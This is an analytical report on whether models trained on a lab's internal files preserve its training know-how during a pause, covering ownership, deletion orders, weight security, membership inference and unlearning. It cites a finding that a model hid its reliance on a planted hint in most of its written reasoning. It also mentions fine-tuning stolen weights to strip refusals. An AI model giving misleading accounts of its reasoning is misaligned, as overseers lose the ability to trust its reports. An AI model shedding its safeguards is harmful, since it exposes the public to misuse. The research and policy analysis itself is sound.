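These scores are judgments, and the model's scores assume ordinary training on a lab's full records, which no lab is known to have done. The model scores higher than the archive only on readiness for use.

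### The archive objection

Everything an internally trained model learned about the lab came from the lab's files, so someone with those files and a capable general model to read them should be able to do at least as well. This is the strongest objection to the fourth premise, and information theory supports it.

Suppose a lab makes its internal model by continuing to pretrain a general model, G, on its archive, A. The new weights, W, are then the result of a calculation on G and A, plus some random numbers. Let K stand for the know-how that a team wants, and let I(K; W) be the number of bits about K that the weights contain. A theorem known as the data processing inequality gives

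I(K; W) ≤ I(K; A, G)

No calculation on the archive and the general model can produce more information about the know-how than the two together already contain.

However, the theorem does not account for the effort of finding a pattern. A pattern can be present in 5,000 incident reports even if nobody has time to find it. A model trained on the reports may have already learned it, as Meta's model did with the company's old investigations, while a general model with a search tool has to find it again every time. That is an advantage, but in the direct comparisons, training added little once a model could search.

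Reinforcement learning can give a model skills that did not come directly from the archive. If a lab turns its old bugs into practice tasks, the model learns from thousands of its own attempts, which the lab may never save. The archive would still contain the tasks and tests, so the lab could repeat the training and probably get a similar model. But a pause might prohibit that training, and a model trained beforehand would then have skills that the holder of the archive could not legally reproduce.

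### Four cases

The value of an internally trained model in a pause therefore depends on what else remains available. The table assumes that the team can still run a good general model, because existing models stay in use by default during a pause.

| | Internally trained model kept | Internally trained model lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Archive kept** | The team can search the files with either model. Internal training helps a little, mainly when a search misses something. | The team searches the files with a general model and loses little. |
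| **Archive lost** | The model may be the fullest surviving written source, with many gaps and no originals to check against. | The team relies on former staff, published research and a general model's skill. |

If the archive survives, losing the internally trained model does the team little harm. If the archive is gone, keeping the model might help a lot, depending on how well people could manage without it. The model would mainly add lab-specific details that are missing from published research and a general model.

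A lab could lose its archive through deletion, perhaps because the company shut down or destroyed its files to satisfy a pause agreement. It could also lose access if a regulator sealed the files. If the regulator left the models running, staff could still question a model about documents they were no longer allowed to open. A regulator could easily make this mistake, because a list of confidential records would naturally include files but might not include model weights.

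A lab's know-how is spread across code repositories, experiment trackers, chat systems and employees' laptops, each with different access rules, and after several years nobody may remember where everything was. Training a model requires someone to gather this material and convert it into one format, so the model could be the only place where it was ever together. If the lab kept a copy of the training data, though, the model would not be the only place, because the copy would also be an archive, and better organised than the original.

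The last possibility is that someone wants a single copy that is easy to move. A model gathers a lot into one file, but the weights of the largest K2 model take up 758 gigabytes. The plain text of a billion-token codebase takes up three to four gigabytes, making it about 200 times smaller. Li's alleged upload of xAI's whole codebase suggests that one engineer can move a codebase alone. Training data is far larger than either, but a model can't reproduce most of it. The model is more attractive to take only if the files are hard to gather or are guarded more closely than the weights.

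### What the Fogbank records left out

Fogbank, a classified warhead material that the United States forgot how to make, is a useful test because the government was short of both records and experienced staff. According to a 2009 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, the nuclear security agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and worked out a process from what remained, but the product had problems.

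Los Alamos National Laboratory described the cause in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* the same year. The new plant's modern method of cleaning one raw material removed a chemical that the old method had left in. That chemical produced an impurity that the finished Fogbank needed to work properly. The original workers had not known this, and their specification set a maximum for the impurity but no minimum.

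Interviewing every retired Fogbank worker would not have uncovered the reason, because none of them knew it. The written specification gave an exact but misleading limit on impurities. A model trained on it would have repeated the limit and might well have explained that impurities were harmful. Comparing old data on impurity levels with new measurements did help. An archive keeps raw measurements like these, while a model's weights mostly lose them, so Fogbank is evidence for keeping the original files, even the parts that look useless.

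Software should have fewer hidden ingredients, since the same code normally does the same thing on the same machine. But a team returning after a five-year pause would probably have different machines. If an old run had been stable only because of how a discontinued chip rounded numbers, the settings file would not record this, and a failure on the new machines would closely resemble Fogbank's.

The archive never directly records tacit knowledge, such as a sense that an error curve looks wrong. A model may learn part of it from records like Google's DIDACT logs, but a team would need the engineers for the rest.

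### Coding agents as record keepers

An engineer fixing a bug used to leave behind only the fix and a short message. The wrong theories, which may have taken most of the day, were not recorded. When a coding agent fixes a bug, the transcript can contain the symptom, each theory, the command that tested it and the result. If the engineer interrupts to say that the agent is looking in the wrong place, the transcript records that too.

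Transcripts of engineers working with AI agents could fill some of the gaps in what labs write down. Suppose a run becomes unstable and an agent recommends going back 1,000 steps, but the engineer tells it to go back 3,500 because the error had started to drift earlier. In the past, the engineer might have said this to a colleague in person. At OpenAI, a lot of such advice probably already appears in transcripts.

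Agent transcripts have weaknesses as records. Engineers often reject a suggestion without explaining why, so the transcript lacks their reason. Because people still do most of the high-level planning, transcripts would contain more about repairing runs than about choosing which ones to start. An agent's written reasoning can also be misleading, and is less reliable than the commands and results in the transcript. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint planted in a question, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

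Better transcripts do not by themselves support the fourth premise, because they improve the archive as much as any model trained on it. That could change if companies delete their records. Companies delete internal messages to protect privacy, save storage or limit what opponents could find in a lawsuit. Google's one-to-one staff chats, for example, used to disappear after 24 hours by default. In 2023 a federal judge, James Donato, found that Google had failed to preserve chats as required for an antitrust case that Epic Games and others had brought against it. According to Beck Reed Riden's commentary, development histories and messages about technical decisions are the most useful evidence in trade-secret cases and also what a defendant most wants to destroy.

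Suppose a lab deletes agent transcripts after 90 days but trains a model on them each month. After a year, most of the original reasoning is gone from the archive, but the model may retain the parts that came up often. The objection that everything is in the archive would then fail. If the lab instead deletes the transcripts before training on them, neither the archive nor the model keeps the reasoning. Lawsuits can require people to keep records they might otherwise delete. The order against Li, for example, barred him from deleting any email or text message since the month he joined xAI. No frontier lab has said publicly how long it keeps its own engineers' agent transcripts and whether it trains on them before deleting them, so it is unclear which of these situations is closest to reality.

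### Verdict on the fourth premise

The claim that a model holds more than a departing employee or an archive is false as stated. An intact archive, read by a capable general model, would be more up to date than an internally trained model and more complete on exact details and the reasons for decisions. It would also be about as ready to use. An internally trained model could well surpass a single departing employee in breadth and in recall of the exact text of common code. It is much less likely to surpass a whole team on the reasons for decisions, at least until the team's members have scattered and forgotten them.

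If the files are gone or out of reach, an internally trained model could plausibly be the most complete written source left, though a patchy one. The people who design a pause would partly decide whether that happens. An agreement that seals or destroys a lab's records but leaves its models running would make those models more valuable and remove the best way to check their answers.

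## Who owns and controls these models today

The fifth premise is that whoever controls an internally trained model during a pause also controls the know-how in it. "Controls" can mean several powers, and different people at a lab hold them. An engineer may be able to copy a model's weights without the right to do so. The directors could order the lab to destroy the weights, but they may not know which servers the weights are on.

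### Four kinds of control

A company with legal title to a model can license or sell it and sue anyone who takes it. Running the model requires the ability to load its weights onto suitable computers and get answers. Copying it requires access to the weights file, which most users never get. Someone using an internal coding assistant, for example, exchanges text with a server, and the weights stay there. The power to order deletion is effective only if the people who look after the copies know where they all are and obey.

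Labs publish little about who holds these powers, so the table below relies partly on how companies and cloud services generally work.

| Power | Who normally holds it | Who else might exercise it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | The company | Partners with licences, within limits |
| Running | Staff, within rules that executives and security staff set | Anyone with a copy and enough chips |
| Copying | Some researchers, infrastructure engineers and security staff | An intruder, or a cloud provider that can read the files |
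| Ordering deletion | Executives, and the board above them | A court or regulator |

A lab's board has the most authority over its models but the least direct access to them. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had legal control of the company, but it could not have kept training models without the people who knew how.

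Many researchers need the weights for experiments, so a lab can't lock them away completely without stopping that work. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to the storage holding its research weights required approval from more than one person. A rule like this lets security staff refuse requests, but it depends on them to notice unusual ones.

The cloud provider owns the machines unless the lab has its own data centres, as Google does. The provider can stop a model by cutting off the lab's account. Encryption can prevent the provider from reading the stored weights if only the lab has the keys. But the chips have to work on decrypted weights while the model runs, so the lab also needs either hardware that shields them from the provider or trust in the provider's staff and contract.

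### Other companies' claims

A lab can own a model and still owe another company access to it. Under the revised partnership that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's research until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. The joint announcement defined research as the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models, and its examples included models meant only for internal use. On those terms, both companies would have had legal rights to an internally trained OpenAI model, even if only one of them had a copy.

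Rivals may also have claims on a lab's models because the lab's engineers use the rivals' tools. Meta strictly limited how its applied AI engineers could use Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, according to internal guidelines seen by The Information. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks because the tools' output might get into its training data and cause "serious escalations with partner companies". The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex* adds that engineers may not use AI output to create test tasks or to analyse code. The terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use output from the companies' models to build competing systems, and Meta is building its own coding assistant, MetaCode.

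The reported reason is distillation, though Meta would also have reason to worry about its private code reaching Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers.

The same problem could affect any lab that trains on transcripts of its engineers using a rival's agent, because each transcript contains both the lab's know-how and the rival's output. Breaking the rival's terms of service would not normally make the rival an owner of the resulting model, but it could give the rival grounds to sue, and a settlement might limit use of the model. According to The Decoder, Elon Musk admitted in April that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

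### What employees can claim

In the United States, copyright law generally gives employers ownership of the code and messages that employees write as part of their jobs, and labs usually have staff sign contracts to the same effect. An engineer whose debugging advice ends up in a model's weights therefore has no share in the model and no general right to have the advice removed.

Privacy law gives employees more grounds for a claim, because training data can include private information as well as work. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reported that a security notice about the exposure listed 45,000 data tables, which included private conversations, performance data, and people's full prompts. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of the data.

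US federal law mostly allows a company to monitor work computers if it has told the staff. Since 2023, California's privacy law has also let employees of large companies ask what personal information their employer holds and request its deletion. An amendment that took effect in January 2025 made clear that personal information can exist in an AI system able to output it. A California engineer could therefore argue that the right to deletion applies to a model that repeats their private messages. The employer could answer that the law lets it keep data for internal uses employees would reasonably expect. It is hard to predict who would win. The claim would not cover technical details such as learning rates, because they aren't personal information.

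Employees have a stronger position in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to have a legal basis for using personal data. Regulators rarely accept employees' consent as that basis, since people can't freely refuse their boss. A lab would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests", which employees can challenge. In Germany, a works council (the elected body that represents staff) must also agree before a company introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

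European regulators might order a lab to delete the model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models developed with personal data. It concluded that such models are not automatically anonymous, and that if a model was trained unlawfully, a regulator could, depending on the case, order the erasure of the dataset or the model. This possibility gives an employee much more power than a claim to ownership would. But a lab could avoid most of the risk by removing names and private chats before training, and the model would still learn nearly all the training know-how.

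### Trade secrets inside weights

Trade-secret law is the main legal protection for training know-how, and it has no registry. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies, however it is stored, if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Details of a failed training run can therefore be a trade secret in an incident report and remain one after training encodes them in a model's weights, provided the lab protects both the report and the weights. The weights can also be a trade secret themselves, even if the lab trained the model only on public text.

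Selling access to such a model would put the lab's trade secrets at risk. American law allows reverse engineering, which means taking apart a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. If customers could get a lab's settings by asking ordinary questions, a court might decide that the lab had not taken reasonable steps to keep those settings secret. Terms of service can forbid such questions, but they bind only people who agree to them. These risks are consistent with the explanation that Google is keeping models trained on its codebase private to protect trade secrets.

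A leak would be worse, because strangers who later got the weights from a public website would be harder to stop. The thief would still be liable, as would anyone who used the weights knowing where they came from. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, the film industry's licensing body sued Andrew Bunner for reposting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. A California appeals court ruled against a preliminary injunction in 2004 because the program had spread so widely that the information in it was probably no longer secret. Weights can spread just as fast. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted a public download link.

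Publishing a model's weights is different from publishing the documents the model was trained on. After a leak, thousands of people might have the weights before anyone asks the model about a particular failed run. The lab would argue that the details of that run are still a trade secret because nobody knows them yet, and a defendant would reply that anyone could find them out by asking. Frequently repeated code would probably lose its protection quickly, since it is the easiest thing to extract. A detail is more likely to remain secret if it takes a thousand attempts to recover and nobody can tell it from something the model made up without seeing the original report. No court seems to have decided such a case.

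### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has made companies delete models as well as data. Everalbum's photo app, Ever, applied facial recognition to most users' pictures by default and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC announced a final settlement that required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had built with users' uploads.

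WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without parental permission. Its 2022 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from them and pay $1.5 million. The order defined these algorithms broadly, to include any model "developed in whole or in part" with the children's data (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022). The company also had to submit a sworn statement that it had destroyed them.

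That definition would suit internally trained models well, because a lab could not avoid such an order by pointing out that its own files were only a tiny share of the training data. The definition might also cover a student model trained on the first model's answers, though this is less certain. Enforcement depends heavily on the company's word. Employees have a good reason not to lie in a sworn statement, but an outsider can't use it to confirm that no copy remains on a forgotten server.

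The legal basis for ordering a company to delete a model is much narrower than the definition of algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces these orders to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested Facebook users' data. The law firm quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, who argued that a company should not profit from illegally collected data or from any algorithm developed with it. She derived the power to order deletion from the FTC's authority to fit a remedy to a violation, but a lab that trains on its own code has usually violated nothing.

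The Everalbum and WW cases therefore show that the US government can write an order to delete a model and get a company to comply, but not that it could order a lab to delete a lawfully trained model because of a pause. Both companies settled, so no court had to rule on how far the power goes. A pause would probably need a new law, and the model's owner might demand compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

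The FTC has also become less keen on these orders. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures" but did not rule them out. A settlement with the dating site OkCupid, released the same day, required no deletion. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the FTC has also cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation.

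OkCupid gave about three million user photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April 2026 that it had deleted them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. It also deleted the models it had trained on them. Deletion could not undo whatever Clarifai's engineers had learned in the nearly 12 years since the company received the photos.

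### Rules for models that never leave the company

Most AI law applies when a company sells or releases something. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, it is still unclear whether the Act covers a model that stays inside its developer. It might, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". A lab might meet that definition if its engineers in Paris used a model running in California. But the Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and a lab could argue that this exemption covers a model built to help its researchers train other models.

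*Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, on ai-act-law.eu, is one of the explanatory passages that precede the EU AI Act's binding articles. It exempts a company's own model if its use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. But the next sentence adds that models with systemic risk, a category that covers the most capable ones, should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". According to Freshfields' summary, the European Commission's guidelines treat internal use that is essential to a product or service for others as placing the model on the market.

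Under these tests, a model that writes code for Google Search could count as essential to a service, and one that traces leaks could affect employees' rights. A model that only helps plan training runs might do neither, although it could hold more training know-how than the other two. If the model were large enough, the sentence on systemic risk would be the best argument for covering it.

California's law, SB 53, is clearer. It took effect in January 2026 and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took over 10²⁶ operations to train, including later changes. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of these models and how they secure unreleased weights, and must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties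 or at least a billion dollars in damage from a single incident, so losing control of training know-how would not qualify. Under the law's incident-reporting rule, a lab must report the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that made it similar to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

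The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is a two-page voluntary commitment, which President Trump called morally binding. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, but Microsoft did not. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", with no exception for models they do not release. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are supposed to check this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews,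 according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Rule | Status | Does it reach internal-only models? | Does it mention training on internal material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement for general-purpose models began in August 2026 | Disputed | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, above its thresholds | No |
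| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes, on similar terms to California | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; signed September 29, 2026 | Its wording includes them | No |

An auditor working under the accord could ask what a model was trained on, but the four layers cover what models can do and whether they misbehave. None of them requires a lab to record which internal files it used to train each model, or who can copy the weights.

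### What a thief would get

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets a working model and its design. If the model was trained on a lab's internal code and records, the weights might also contain part of the method for building the next one. The thief could question the model for years on private computers, where the lab could not log the questions or cut off access, and could fine-tune it to remove any refusals. The lab could not get a court order to keep the model from revealing what it learned, as it could with a departing engineer.

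The lab's original files would still be more useful to a thief than the model's weights, and they are also harder to protect because they are smaller. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying out the weights of the largest *K2-Horizon* model would take a week, which gives the security team time to notice, while copying the text of a billion-token codebase would take less than an hour.

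At the time, Anthropic also required two people to approve some kinds of access, and it counted more than 100 security controls in all. It did not claim that the same security standard would stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who already has access to the systems that process weights. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research systems could send data only to approved internet addresses. Outsiders have little way to check how well any of these measures work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and proposed five levels of security. The highest level was meant to withstand the most capable states, and RAND thought reaching it would take years and government help.

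An internally trained model can also leak know-how without anyone copying the model. A file system can limit sensitive code to a small group, but a model trained on that code doesn't preserve the limits on each file. Anyone allowed to use the model could ask about a project they were never cleared for, and might get a partly correct answer. The lab could limit the model to people with clearance for everything in its training data, but then few of the engineers it was meant to help could use it.

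Labs have mostly set a model's security level by what it can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or automate AI research. A small model trained on a lab's incident reports could get a low level because it isn't dangerous to the public. The lab might then protect it less than the reports themselves.

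## Whether the know-how could be detected in a model or removed from it

A pause agreement might require labs to lock up models trained on their internal code and records, or to remove the internal know-how from them. An inspector would first have to tell these models apart from the rest. Two models of the same size and design look alike from the outside, even if one was trained partly on a lab's incident reports and the other only on public text.

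### Training records

The most direct evidence is the training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) worked with OLMo 2, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the order in which the model processed it. They searched about nine terabytes of that data for passages of 40 words or more that also appeared in their test documents, to identify which documents the model had not trained on.

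An inspector could search in the same way through a frontier lab's training data for passages from the lab's repositories. If the records of that data were complete, the search would nearly settle whether a model had been trained on those passages. But frontier labs keep these records private, and an inspector who suspects gaps in them has to examine the model.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A model usually predicts a text slightly better after training on it, so the simplest method is to guess that the model trained on the text if its prediction error is low. But a low error may only mean that the text is predictable, so stronger methods compare the error with that of a reference model that did not train on the text.

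Researchers usually score these methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to make one of the strongest known methods as effective as possible, but it stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried 18 methods on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and the best averaged 0.68. On source code, even the more effective methods averaged only 0.59 for Python and 0.64 for Java.

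Earlier studies reported scores of around 0.8, but many of them compared texts that differed in other ways. One popular test set used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training texts and articles from after 2023 as the unseen ones. A program can separate the two groups by the events they mention, without consulting the model. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) checked six such datasets with a classifier that only counted words, and found large differences between the training texts and the unseen texts in all six. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) recommended discarding the datasets it had examined.

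*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons why it is hard to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text, even with a fair test. Training on a text only once may leave little trace, and unseen texts share so many phrases with the training data that the two are hard to tell apart.

In the cleanest experiment so far, Banaei and colleagues formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by subject, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2's training with the chosen documents added, and compared the result with the official model, which had otherwise trained on the same data in the same order. No real inspector would have such a good reference model. Even so, their main method caught only 3.8 per cent of the new documents that the model had trained on once, at a threshold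 that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unseen documents.

So if a lab's incident report appeared once in training, a test strict enough to be fair to the lab would probably miss it. Repetition makes detection much easier. In the same experiment, the method detected 79 per cent of papers that appeared eight times in training, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

A regulator would usually want to know whether the lab had trained on its incident reports at all, rather than on one particular report, and many weak signals can together give a clear answer. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was a copy of the model saved before the final stage, which is still far fewer than the number of files a frontier lab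 has.

### Comparing prediction errors

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a lab trained a model on its engineering files. Before training, the lab had set aside some of those files at random. The inspector measures log-perplexity, the average prediction error per token, for the suspect model and for an older model the lab trained only on public text. The numbers in this table are invented.

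| Text | Older model | Suspect model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal files the lab may have trained on | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Internal files set aside at random | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Similar public code, too new for either model's training | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The suspect model does better on everything, so its improvement of 0.08 on public code is probably general progress. But it improved by 0.10 more on the files in question than on the ones the lab set aside. The lab chose which files to set aside at random, so a gap that size across hundreds of files is strong evidence that the model trained on the files in question. In the OLMo experiment, the effect grew from about 0.02 for one copy of a document to 0.08 for four and 0.16 for eight. If a frontier model behaved like that much smaller one, a gap of 0.10 would suggest that it trained on each file several times.

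The remaining difference of 0.07 between the set-aside files and the public code is harder to interpret. The model may have trained on other internal files that resemble the set-aside ones, or it may have improved more on this type of code for unrelated reasons.

Leaving out the set-aside files would be a serious mistake. In the OLMo experiment, training on some scientific papers improved the model's predictions of papers it had not trained on by 0.042. Training on a particular paper improved its predictions of that paper by only another 0.023. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. An inspector who compared a lab's private code with ordinary code from GitHub could make the same error.

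*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that without a proper sample of comparable unseen texts, nobody can know how often a detection method gives false alarms. An author suing an AI company can seldom produce such a sample, but a lab can easily hold back files at random. OpenAI already keeps some of its own code out of training to measure its base models. If it chose those files at random, they could serve as such a sample.

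The comparison can show that a lab trained a model on its files, but not what anyone could learn about them from the model. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a training text and how easily they could extract it. A rule covering every internally trained model would therefore apply to some that retain almost nothing useful.

### Planted markers

An inspector could also plant markers in a lab's records before a model is trained on them. *Copyright traps* are made-up passages that authors add to their work to reveal copying, and *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the idea to AI training. In a lab, the inspector could draw one string at random from a thousand similar ones and put it in the incident log. If the next model was not trained on the log, it would have a one in a thousand chance of predicting that string better than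 the other 999. With a second marker, the chance of both happening would be one in a million. Separate markers in the code, the logs and the staff chats would show which of them the lab had used for training.

Markers solve the problem of finding comparable unseen text, because the inspector can compare the planted strings with similar ones that were left out. But they cannot be used to test models that already exist. A marker that appears only once may leave too little trace to detect, and planting many identical copies may not help, because developers routinely delete exact duplicates from training data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found that copies with small variations survive this cleaning and that models still memorise them.

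*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 for its markers even if someone paraphrases the whole text before training. It takes its effect sizes from earlier membership-inference studies, so the result is closer to a forecast than to a test on a frontier model.

Internal files also contain accidental markers, such as 40-character commit identifiers. Nobody could guess these, so a model that completed several correctly would almost certainly have trained on text containing them. Failure to complete them would be weak evidence that it had not, since most appear only a few times.

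### What a lab would have to show

To run the prediction-error comparison, an inspector needs the probability that the model assigns to each token, which most commercial services don't reveal in full. The inspector also needs the internal files, a random sample of them that the lab kept out of training, and a reference model as similar as possible to the suspect one. If the lab trained on internal material only at the end, through continued pretraining, a copy saved just before that stage could serve as the reference. The lab could hand over the finished model for the test, since in OLMo 2, 89 per cent of the average effect remained after later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

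A lab has good reasons to refuse inspectors access to its files. The files contain know-how that it wants to keep secret, and an inspector who reads a few hundred incident reports could pass it on. Training records can also become evidence in copyright cases. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* notes that developers had become more reluctant to describe their training data, partly because of such lawsuits.

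As a compromise, the inspector could choose the files at random, watch the test run on the lab's own computers and take away only the average errors. The inspector would still need to confirm that the tested model was the one the lab uses, for instance by checking its weights against a fingerprint filed earlier with an auditor. A lab could also try to manipulate any of these tests, so a clean result would be more convincing if several kinds of evidence agreed.

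### Unlearning

Once an inspector has identified a model that has the know-how, the surest way to remove it is to delete the whole model, as US regulators have required in some privacy cases. But deletion also destroys the model's other abilities. Unlearning is an attempt to remove only the know-how by changing the model's weights.

The simplest method for removing know-how, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text, while normal training on other text protects the model's remaining abilities. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal calculations when it processes the unwanted text. After either method, the model usually answers questions about the removed subject badly.

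Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes information or only hides it. They used three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B to remove sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and asked it about the rest. Learning the date of one event does not reveal the date of another, so a model that had lost the remaining facts should have had to guess. The retrained model instead recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

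If the same held for a lab's know-how, someone with a few hundred old incident reports might be able to recover others that no longer existed anywhere else. But when the researchers added invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, retraining recovered less than 35 per cent with two of the three methods. Internal facts that a lab added in a short, late stage of training may therefore be easier to remove than those from pretraining, although this result comes from a single dataset.

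Research since then has made recovery harder, at least in small models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of test with multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. RMU cut the original model's score from 57.6 per cent to 28.7, but retraining brought it back to 54.6. With the best new combination of methods, the model scored 25.9 after unlearning and only 31.6 after retraining, with little loss of general knowledge. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) retrained its models on a tenth of the removed text, and its best version stayed close to a model that had never trained on any of it.

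More persistent retraining can still recover removed knowledge. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), models regained most of the removed text after ten passes over training data that included it, even when the paper's own method had been used to remove it. Some of that was probably plain relearning, since ten passes would teach the text to almost any model. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities that RMU had suppressed. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model badly.

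There is less research on unlearning for code, which *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) called largely unexplored. *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning* (2025) cut direct leaks of sensitive data by up to 72 per cent while keeping over 95 per cent of the models' coding performance, but the models could still reveal some of that data indirectly. That reduction might be enough for a company worried about occasional leaks to customers, but it would not be enough for a regulator worried about someone questioning the model for years.

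Unlearning also requires the labs' internal files, which provide examples of what to remove and let an inspector write test questions with known answers. If the files were destroyed first under a pause agreement, nobody could properly remove the know-how from the models or check whether it was gone.

### Leaving the material out, or training a clean copy

Removing knowledge from a model's training data is much harder to reverse than suppressing it after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons. The models kept their general abilities and resisted learning the missing material during up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of it. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining.

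In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and phrases from training data, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was far less effective, with a factor of about 30 instead of 7,000, because medical information also appears in documents about other subjects. They recall that GPT-2 similarly learned some French from stray phrases in English web pages.

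*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) got a less reassuring result from filtering alone. After training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, a filtered model with a billion parameters could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. It needed 2.1 million tokens when the researchers also suppressed medical knowledge at intervals throughout pretraining. The gap between 100,000 tokens and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* is probably due to what each paper measured. *Deep Ignorance* tested particular facts, whereas a model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, which it can do quickly.

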